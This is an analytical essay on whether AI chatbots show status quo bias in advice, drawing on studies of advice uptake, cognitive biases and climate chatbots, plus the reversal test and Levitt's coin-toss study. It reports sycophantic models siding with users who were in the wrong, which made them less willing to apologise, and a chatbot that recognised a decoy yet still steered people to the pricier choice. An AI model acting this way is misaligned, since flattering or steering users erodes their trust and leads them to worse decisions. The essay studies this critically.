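More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). They mostly use it for practical guidance, writing and finding information. Outside work, they ask it questions more often than they have it produce something. Practical guidance makes up 28.8% of use worldwide, according to OpenAI data cited in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). It made up 14.7% of that study's own sample of Australian conversations, but the sample came from WildChat, a public collection of chats whose contributors may not be typical users.

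OpenAI's "practical guidance" category is a poor match for the Waterloo questions. It includes tutoring and workout plans, while OpenAI classifies questions about recipes and products to buy as finding information.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a narrower definition, covering only people who ask what they should do in their own lives. The company started with a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026, and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. People asked for personal guidance in about 38,000 of these (6%). The most common subjects were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). This definition would exclude the staffer's question about wind turbines, though a question about replacing a furnace might count as personal finance.

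Neither company's figures show how many people ask about cars, heating or climate policy, but the number could be large even if such questions are rare. If one in a thousand ChatGPT users asked about buying a car in a year, that would be a million people.

A British project called QUBELL may provide better figures for energy. EDRC's *Quantifying prevalence of use and biases in energy-related advice* describes a plan to survey people in the UK about whether they use LLMs for energy advice, how much they trust them, and how the advice affects their decisions. The researchers also planned to test at least three LLMs on questions about cutting bills, choosing a tariff, and shifting electricity use to times that suit the grid. They intended to publish by mid-2026, but in August the project's page still listed planned outputs and no results.

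The page includes an example in which a trivial change to a prompt changed ChatGPT's advice about heating appliances. This is a different problem from status quo bias. If small changes in wording push some users towards heat pumps and others away from them, the effects on emissions partly cancel, unlike those of a consistent bias.

### How many people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the advice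 was about something consequential or hard to reverse, more than 60% said they had followed it.

These figures probably overstate the chatbot's influence. They rely on people's own reports, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The chatbot may also advise people to do something they already planned to do, such as see a doctor, so following the advice doesn't mean it changed anything. The control group doesn't solve this problem, because it shows how often people take suggestions about hobbies, but not what people with the same personal problems would have done without the chatbot.

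A chatbot's influence is even harder to measure when the chatbot advises people to keep an existing option. Someone who asks about their gas furnace and is told to keep it can follow the advice by doing nothing, which they might have done anyway, so even a follow rate of 100% would be weak evidence of the chatbot's influence.

In the UK trial, people who found the advice more surprising were more likely to follow it, which is some evidence that people don't only follow advice they already agreed with. The researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, so something else could explain the link. If surprise does make advice more persuasive, suggestions to change may persuade people more than suggestions to keep things as they are, which rarely surprise anyone.

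It is unclear whether chatbots have more influence when they know more about the user. Luettgau and colleagues found that giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. But *Tailored to you* (2026), which studied people over repeated sessions, found that advice uptake was initially lower with two personalised chatbots than with an ordinary one (Cohen's d of 0.35 and 0.41, fairly small to moderate effects). Uptake then rose slightly from session to session in all groups.

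*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment that examined patients' medical care instead of asking them whether they had followed advice. Patients had access to a chatbot until the end of a doctor's visit. The chatbot affected diagnostic testing, including at visits three to six months later, although patients with access didn't see doctors more often. The lasting effect may have come from the original conversation or from patients continuing to consult other AI tools.

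In that experiment, the patient used the chatbot, but a doctor would normally have to agree to a test. Other people, such as colleagues and ministers, would also have to agree with a chatbot's advice to a political staffer before it affected policy. The healthcare result suggests that a chatbot can influence a decision even when someone else has to approve it, though a policy usually needs the agreement of many more people than a blood test does.

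Buying things inside an AI platform would amplify the effect of any status quo bias, according to the University of Waterloo. A user who can buy a recommended product immediately has less time to reconsider than one who reads a recommendation and then visits a car dealer.

### What people would have chosen otherwise

The most direct way to measure the effect of biased answers is to give them to some people and give unbiased answers to others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first tested 11 models, partly on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, the models answered that the writer was not at fault.

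The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict and an AI's response to it, then answered as if they were the person in the story. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. Both experiments randomly assigned people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. People gave ratings from 1 to 7, and the table shows how much higher or lower these were with the sycophantic AI.

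| Rating | Imagined conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The final version of the study, which *Science* published in March 2026, had more than 2,400 participants and found the same pattern. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that people rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice that one was biased.

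A single conversation can therefore change what people intend to do. But the effects were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, and the researchers measured willingness to apologise, not actual apologies. The effects could be even smaller for a decision as expensive as buying a car.

Sycophancy may also be more persuasive than status quo bias because it tells people what they want to hear. Advice to keep a petrol car would please a user who wanted to avoid the expense of a new one, but it might annoy a user who was excited about going electric. Status quo bias may therefore most influence people who were already reluctant to change, some of whom would have kept the old car anyway.

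Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment for status quo bias. Researchers could ask people who are about to replace a car to discuss the choice with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to treat existing and new options alike. The difference in what the two groups bought would be the effect of the bias.

The effect also depends on whom people would have asked for advice without a chatbot. Anthropic notes that transcripts can't show this, or whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Friends and car dealers may have status quo bias too. If a friend would also have recommended a petrol car, the chatbot's bias makes no difference to the sale.

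### Human biases with and without AI

Advice from a chatbot can also reduce people's own biases. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults from the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares four groups. The first had no AI, the second could choose to consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini, and the third saw the chatbot's advice by default. The fourth had a "reflective" chatbot, which asked questions to help people think instead of giving answers.

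Each group faced four scenarios, and each scenario tested one bias:

- **Sunk cost:** A volunteer has booked a hotel room for a meeting, then learns that a library offers a better room for free. The bias is the extra share who keep the hotel when they have already paid $300 instead of $30, neither of which is refundable.
- **Outcome bias:** A taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport. The bias is the extra share who choose the worse route next time if the passenger missed the flight.
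- **Anchoring:** People estimate how many babies are born in the US each day after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000. The bias is the difference between the two groups' median estimates.
- **Decoy effect:** People choose between a cheap and an expensive magazine subscription. Half also see a clearly inferior option at the higher price, which can make the expensive subscription look like a bargain. The bias is the drop in the share who choose the cheap one.

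| Bias | No AI | Optional AI | AI by default | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring | 24,000 births | 10,000 births | 2,000 births | 20,000 births |
| Decoy effect | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

Default advice reduced the first three biases but tripled the decoy effect. When the inferior subscription was present, the chatbot could identify it as a decoy and still recommend the expensive subscription. Optional advice clearly reduced only anchoring, and also increased the decoy effect. The reflective chatbot did not clearly change any of the four biases.

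The hotel scenario is the closest to status quo bias, because the booked room is the existing option. Among people who had paid the full $300, about 52% kept the hotel without AI, compared with about 32% when the chatbot's advice appeared by default. The chatbot emphasised that the library was better whatever the volunteer had already spent. This shows that a chatbot can move people away from an existing arrangement when the alternative is clearly better. The Waterloo policy dilemmas have no clearly better option, so the framing has more room to influence the advice.

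The results are less certain than they appear in the table, because many people quit before finishing. About 94% of the group without AI completed the study, compared with 70% of those who saw advice by default and 65% of those with the reflective chatbot. People who had to wait for the chatbot's answers may have lost patience. If those who quit would have answered very differently from those who stayed, some of the effects could be much smaller or reversed.

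At the end, BIT also had everyone make two similar decisions without AI, about gym classes and a cinema ticket. The groups did not differ significantly in bias, so people who had received good advice had apparently not learned to avoid the bias themselves. Biased advice might also affect only the decision a user asks about, although this experiment lasted only a few minutes and people may use chatbots for years.

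### Chatbots that promote climate action

Other trials have tested whether chatbots can move people towards lower emissions. In *9 myths about electric vehicles have taken hold*, Bretter, Hornsey and Pearson describe their study in *Nature Energy*. They asked 4,200 people in four countries who did not own an electric car about nine false or misleading claims, such as that electric cars are more likely to catch fire than petrol cars. People agreed with the claims in 36% of their responses and disagreed in 23%.

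In a separate experiment, some Americans discussed their views with ChatGPT, some read a fact sheet from the US Department of Energy, and a control group did neither. People in the first two groups believed fewer of the claims than the control group, and still did ten days later. According to the Australian Museum's *EV myths drive Aussies wrong way down electric avenue*, the chat lasted three rounds, and both it and the fact sheet produced "modest increases in pro-EV sentiment". The University of Queensland's *Conspiracy mentality drives misinformation about EVs* (2025) says the researchers also wanted to increase people's intention to buy an electric car. None of these accounts reports whether anyone bought one.

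In *Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms*, Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues (2026) used similar three-round conversations with 2,405 people who held negative beliefs about wind farms. Afterwards, participants agreed less with misinformation and supported wind policy more. But some effects faded, and ChatGPT did not always work better than written information. According to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, another Australian study found that conversations with ChatGPT had small and inconsistent effects on climate sceptics, and that these effects also tended to fade.

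These trials show that chatbots can change people's views in conversations about a particular subject. They are weaker evidence about ordinary advice, where a user wants help with a decision and may not mention the climate.

The trial by Remshard and colleagues comes closer, because it included an ordinary chatbot. They divided 1,201 climate-concerned Americans into four groups. Three groups looked into which actions cut emissions most, one using a personalised chatbot with added climate information, one using an ordinary chatbot and one using a web search. The fourth did nothing beforehand. Everyone then rated how likely they were to take various actions and ranked the actions by their effect on emissions.

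| Group | Intention to take high-impact actions (higher is better) | Error in ranking actions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised climate chatbot | 3.56 | 4.01 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 3.43 | 4.23 |
| Web search | 3.36 | 4.18 |
| No research | 3.40 | 4.26 |

The personalised chatbot clearly increased intentions compared with the web search, but the increase compared with doing no research narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot made no significant difference to support for climate policies. Its users ranked the actions more accurately than people who used the ordinary chatbot or did no research, but their better knowledge did not explain their stronger intentions.

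Remshard and colleagues suggest that ordinary chatbots may also motivate people, since the two chatbots' effects on intentions did not differ significantly. The averages give little support for this, because people who used the ordinary chatbot scored only 0.03 higher than people who did nothing, but 0.13 lower than people who used the personalised chatbot.

The result also gives no sign that an ordinary chatbot talks people out of climate action. If one did, its users' intentions would have been lower than those of the people who did nothing. But these users were already concerned about the climate and asked about it directly. Someone who just asks which car to buy might get different advice.

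People also differ in how much they trust what chatbots say about the climate. In an experiment with American adults, *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) found that perceived credibility depended mainly on the person. It was higher among younger people, people who were more familiar with ChatGPT and people who accepted the scientific consensus. Chatbots may therefore be least persuasive to the people whose views on climate change differ most from the evidence.

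### Asking for the case for something new

Wynes suggests asking a chatbot for the case for doing something new. No published study appears to have tested whether this leads to better decisions, but some of the experiments above offer clues.

BIT's reflective chatbot is the nearest equivalent, because its instructions included asking users to consider the opposite perspective. It did not clearly reduce any of the four biases. Among people who had paid only a small deposit for the hotel, about 30% of those with the reflective chatbot kept the booking rather than switching, compared with 23% of those without AI.

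Wynes's suggestion would give users arguments, not just questions like those the reflective chatbot asked. In the hotel scenario, people switched more often when the chatbot gave them direct advice, so the suggestion is more promising than the reflective chatbot's results alone would imply.

Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical of the user, according to Stanford University. A similar instruction might reduce status quo bias, though nobody seems to have tested this on the Waterloo dilemmas.

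The suggestion only helps people who know about the bias and remember to ask. A company could help everyone else by changing its chatbot's default instructions, but it would first need to know that the change improved the advice.

"Something new" also doesn't always mean lower emissions. In the turbine example, arguing for the new option would mean arguing for giving up some emissions savings. A user who asked for the strongest case for each option, including leaving things as they are, would get useful arguments whichever option was better for the climate. The decoy result is a reason for caution even then, because a chatbot's reasoning can sound logical and still lead people to a worse choice.

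A good test would use decisions with a clearly better option, the existing one in half the cases and the new one in the other half. One group would ask a chatbot for ordinary advice, another for the case for something new, and a third for the case for each option. If Wynes's suggestion works, more people should switch when the new option is better, but not when the existing one is. If more people switched in both cases, the request would have replaced a bias towards the existing option with a bias towards change.

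## When keeping the existing option is the right advice

The two framings of the turbine example state the same facts, but a policy that has run for years differs from a proposal in other ways. Some of these differences are good reasons to treat the policy and the proposal differently, and advice based on them isn't biased.

### Reasons to keep what exists

Change usually costs something. *The Reversal Test*, a 2006 paper by the philosophers Bostrom and Ord, gives the example of the United States and the metric system. Few people doubt that metric units are better, but converting the whole country could cost more than it is worth. A turbine pause would be much cheaper to introduce, though someone would still have to write the rule, reprogram the turbines and check that operators obeyed it.

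People also make plans around existing rules. If the rules don't require a pause, a wind farm's owner may have signed contracts to deliver electricity all year, and if they do, the owner may have scheduled repairs for the days when the turbines are stopped. A change in either direction would hurt someone who had planned sensibly.

An existing policy also has a track record. If a pause is already in force, the 1% loss can be measured, but for a proposed pause it can only be forecast. The same reasoning supports Wynes's remark that a preference for the status quo might be good for "proven medical advice", since doctors have good reason to prefer a treatment that has done well in large trials to an untested one. The justification is the trial evidence rather than the treatment's age, so a new drug with equally good evidence would deserve equal consideration.

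A policy's existence is also evidence that somebody had reasons for it. Suppose half of all proposed bird protection measures are worth having, and governments adopt 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, they adopt 30 good measures and 10 bad ones, so an existing measure has a 75% chance of being worth having, compared with 50% for a proposal. A chatbot that reads only a few sentences about a pause could reasonably take this into account, because the prompt may leave out a treaty obligation or a promise that helped the wind farm get planning permission. This argument is weaker if the staffer's question suggests that someone in the government already wants the new pause or doubts the old one.

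The argument for keeping the existing option is stronger when the chatbot knows little about the user's circumstances, because whoever chose the existing furnace or policy probably knew more. But that ignorance is mainly a reason for the chatbot to ask questions or answer tentatively. It doesn't justify firmly telling one staffer not to introduce a policy and another to keep it.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, the philosopher Nebel (2015) gives the effort of deciding as another reason to keep an existing option. A cyclist may take the same route every day because looking for a better one isn't worth the trouble. This reason mostly stops applying once someone asks a chatbot for advice, since they have already chosen to think about the decision.

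### How large a gap these reasons could justify

Suppose an adviser thinks that protecting the birds is worth giving up 40% of the turbines' emissions savings. Changing the rules, in either direction, costs the equivalent of another 5%. The adviser should then:

- introduce a new pause only if it gives up 35% or less, because the benefit must also cover the cost of the change
- keep an existing pause if it gives up 45% or less, because repealing one that gives up 42%, for example, would gain 2% and cost 5%

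Between 35% and 45%, the right advice is to keep the pause if it exists and not to introduce it if it doesn't. The width of this range equals the cost of introducing the pause plus the cost of repealing it. Since the Waterloo experiment used every whole percentage from 1 to 100, this adviser would show no bias but still have proceed rates of 35% and 45%, a gap of 10 points.

To match the chatbots' rates of 34% and 70%, the benefit would have to be 52% and the switching cost 18% in each direction. That switching cost is very high for a turbine pause, because the pause reduces the savings every year, while the harm from changing the rules mostly occurs once. Over ten years, 18% a year adds up to 180% of one year's savings, so changing the rules would have to do as much harm as losing the wind farm's entire climate benefit for almost two years.

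Doubts about forecasts could also explain the whole gap, but only if the adviser expected new plans to cost about twice as much as the prompt stated (70 ÷ 34). Doubling the stated cost would be too pessimistic for a pause, because operators can estimate the lost electricity from past wind records.

Several smaller reasons together are more plausible. In this example, the benefit of the pause is worth 60% of the savings, and each row adds a reason to those before it:

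| Reason added | Largest loss accepted for a new pause | Largest loss accepted for an existing pause | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| A change in either direction costs 3% | 57% | 63% | 6 points |
| New plans cost a fifth more than forecast | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| Existing plans have a tenth more benefit than the prompt describes | 47% | 69% | 22 points |

Although these invented figures are fairly generous to the chatbots, they leave 14 of the 36 points unexplained. Larger figures would explain more, and a policy on equality or consumer freedoms may be harder to change than a turbine pause. Good reasons for keeping the existing option could therefore explain a substantial part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

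The cost of changing the rules could also explain individual pairs of answers. A chatbot that rejects a new pause at a cost of 1% and keeps an existing one at the same cost might value the benefit to birds at 0.9% and the cost of changing the rules at 0.2%. A new pause would then do slightly more harm than good, and repealing an existing one would gain only 0.1%, less than the cost of the change. The average gap is stronger evidence of bias than any single pair, because the cost of changing the rules would have to be large to explain it, while a small cost can explain a pair when the decision is close.

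Researchers could remove most of these reasons by changing the prompts. Samuelson and Zeckhauser told their students that taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant. In a prompt about turbines, researchers could state that changing the rules would cost almost nothing, that measurements at a similar wind farm had confirmed the 1%, and that no legal obligations applied. Neither the University of Waterloo nor ScholarPeer mentions such statements in the study's prompts. A gap that stayed near 36 points after researchers added them would be very hard to defend.

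In Nebel's more fanciful version of the same idea, a genie offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, replacing all the signs and giving drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would agree that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left.

### The reversal test

Another way to look for bias is to ask why the present arrangement would be better than the alternatives on both sides of it. Bostrom and Ord developed this test for a debate about human enhancement. Many people thought that raising human intelligence by genetic engineering would have bad consequences overall, even if it were medically safe. Bostrom and Ord asked whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most opponents would say no, so their view implies that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it.

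The reversal test applies to any quantity that can go up or down. If someone thinks a change in one direction would be bad, they then consider a change in the other direction. If they reject that too, they need to explain why the present value is better than a higher or lower one. Bostrom and Ord reason that most quantities have many possible values, and small changes could improve all but a few of them, so the present value is unlikely to be one of those few by luck. A person who can't give an explanation may have status quo bias.

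Suppose an existing policy stops the turbines for 20 days a year, and a chatbot advises against extending the pause to 30 days. The next step in the test is to ask the chatbot about cutting the pause to 10 days. If it supports the cut, it isn't defending the status quo, because its advice implies that the pause is already too long. If it rejects both changes, its advice needs a reason why 20 days is best.

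A good reason to keep the 20-day pause would be that most of the birds pass during those days, so a longer pause would protect few more birds and a shorter one would leave many at risk. The cost of changing the rules could also be a good reason, if it is large enough. "The current policy strikes a reasonable balance" isn't a good reason, because a chatbot could use it to defend a pause of any length.

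Researchers could check a chatbot's answer by changing the current number of days in otherwise identical prompts. The birds' migration dates don't depend on what the government has decided, so if the chatbot defended 10, 20 and 30 days in turn as the best match for the migration, at least two of its explanations would be wrong.

The test works less well for a new pause. If the turbines now run all year, the current pause is zero days and can't be shortened. Preferring zero days is also less suspicious than preferring 20, since zero is the best choice whenever even a short pause would do more harm than good. The test could therefore help show whether chatbots defend existing policies for bad reasons, but not whether they are right to reject new ones.

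Failing to support change in either direction doesn't prove bias. Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible defences of the present value:

- **Adaptation:** Evolution may have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The nearest equivalent for a policy would be a number that officials had adjusted repeatedly after counting birds.
- **Transition costs:** The present value may not be the best, but moving to a better one may cost too much.
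- **Risk:** A change might do much more harm than good.
- **Person-affecting ethics:** On some moral views, we have no general reason to create different people with better lives. This matters for genetic engineering but hardly for turbines.

They accept that such defences sometimes succeed. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. But they think people tend to exaggerate transition costs, which occur once, while the benefits of a change can be permanent. They also point out that an uncertain change may turn out better or worse than expected, so uncertainty is a reason to keep the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

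### The double reversal test

A second test deals with transition costs and risk more directly. Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly lowers everyone's intelligence. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises it by the same amount, and using it seems clearly right. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make people more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to the water to prevent this.

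The result is the same as if people had used the therapy without any poison. Someone who would use the therapy in the first situation and leave the water alone in the second therefore has a strong reason to support enhancement in general. Their decision not to restore the poison already accounts for the costs and risks of living with higher intelligence.

"Status quo" can mean the present level of something or what happens if nobody acts, and the example separates the two. The gene therapy preserves the present level, while leaving the water alone is what happens if nobody acts. A turbine pause that is due to expire would also separate these meanings, so it could help distinguish status quo bias from omission bias in chatbots.

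### Objections to the reversal tests

Some of the disagreement is about how to define status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord define it as an inappropriate preference, so for them it is always a mistake. Nebel defines it as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and argues that this can be fully rational.

For the more substantial objection, Nebel applies a principle from the philosopher G. A. Cohen to the reversal test. Cohen thought that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. Job, in the Bible, still has reason to regret losing his children even though he later has ten more. On this view, someone could reject both higher and lower human intelligence because either would damage ways of life that people value now. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change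 may still outweigh the reason to preserve what exists.

Cohen's principle does little to justify the chatbots' advice. It applies to existing things that are valuable, and a rule about turbines is rarely valuable in itself. The birds are valuable, but they exist in both framings, so the principle supports the pause equally in both. It can even support changing a policy or replacing a furnace, because high emissions threaten existing forests, coastlines and communities.

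Other philosophers question the test. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of defending the present value, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that inclinations such as status quo bias probably still have some adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord's discussion of evolution contains a reply. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce but can harm them where it is plentiful. Likewise, a tendency that once protected people from dangerous experiments may be a poor guide to buying a heating system.

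### A coin toss for major decisions

The reversal test requires people to give reasons, but it can't show whether those who make a change end up better off. The economist Steven Levitt studied this in *Heads or Tails* (2016), using a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. He collected 22,511 usable tosses over about a year, for decisions ranging from quitting a job or ending a relationship to getting a tattoo. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant keeping things as they were. Two and six months later, he surveyed people about what they had done and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10.

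People who made a change were happier, but this may be because they differed from the others to begin with. The coin toss avoids this problem by sorting people at random. For important decisions, getting heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. To estimate how a change affected the happiness of people whom the coin persuaded, Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by this difference in behaviour. The table shows the estimated effect in happiness points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

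| Decisions | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Important | +0.6 (−0.4 to +1.5) | +2.2 (+0.9 to +3.4) |
| Less important | −0.1 (−0.3 to +0.2) | −0.1 (−0.5 to +0.3) |

If people who can't decide were weighing their options well, changing and staying should work out equally well on average. But for important decisions, changing worked out better after six months, which suggests that these people had been too cautious. In the 2021 journal version of *Heads or Tails*, Levitt reports that people whose coin toss came up in favor of change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

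This weakens the argument that an adviser who knows little about a person should recommend keeping things as they are. Telling everyone in this group to make no change would apparently have been worse advice than a coin toss, which uses no information about the person.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The coin changed the behaviour of only about one person in nine on important decisions, so a small error in the happiness figures causes a large error in the estimated effect. If chance had widened the difference between the heads and tails groups by 0.1 points, the estimated effect would be about 0.9 points too high. For quitting a job, the estimate is 5.2 points, which is implausibly large on a scale from 1 to 10.

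Participants were also an unusual group who tended to be young, male and highly educated, and most had come through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books. Only 8,159 six-month surveys came back. Levitt checked for distortions using reports from some participants' friends and relatives, and found that people who had followed the coin were more likely to answer. He found no clear sign that happy people were especially likely to answer after getting heads, which would have been a more serious problem.

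The results apply best to people who are already torn about a major decision in their own lives. Someone who casually asks which car to buy may not be. A person's own happiness is also the wrong measure for a turbine pause, which benefits birds, and for much of the benefit of a heat pump, which goes to other people.

### Why climate might be different

The argument that chatbots' bias harms the climate holds only if most existing arrangements cause high emissions, chatbots favour them more than the reasons for keeping them justify, and people act on the advice. ScholarPeer supports the first claim by linking to a report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

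The argument also assumes that cutting emissions quickly matters enough to outweigh the usual reasons for keeping what exists. That depends partly on values, since someone could accept all of climate science and still give household budgets or other goals more weight against emissions than Wynes does.

Suppose a heat pump costs a household €4,000 more than a new gas furnace over its lifetime and saves 30 tonnes of CO2. The heat pump is worth the extra money if avoiding a tonne of CO2 is worth more than about €133. An adviser who uses the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of €300 a tonne would value the avoided emissions at €9,000 and should recommend the heat pump. An adviser who uses €73, the average price in the European carbon market in 2025, would value them at €2,190 and should recommend the furnace. Neither adviser has status quo bias if each would apply the same price to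 a household that already had a heat pump.

A person who prefers the lower price would therefore reject some of the criticism of chatbots. DeWeerdt writes that the models favour the existing option "even when the status quo is anti-climate". For this person, high emissions are a reason against an option, but not a decisive one, so advice to keep a gas furnace may be correct.

But the lower price doesn't justify advice that depends on the framing. A chatbot that values emissions at €73 a tonne should use that figure whether a policy is new or old. People who want to repeal an expensive climate policy also have reason to object to the bias, since it would make a chatbot more likely to recommend keeping the policy once it was in force.

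People who disagree about the climate could therefore agree that chatbots should treat new and existing options consistently, even though they would still disagree about whether chatbots should also encourage change.
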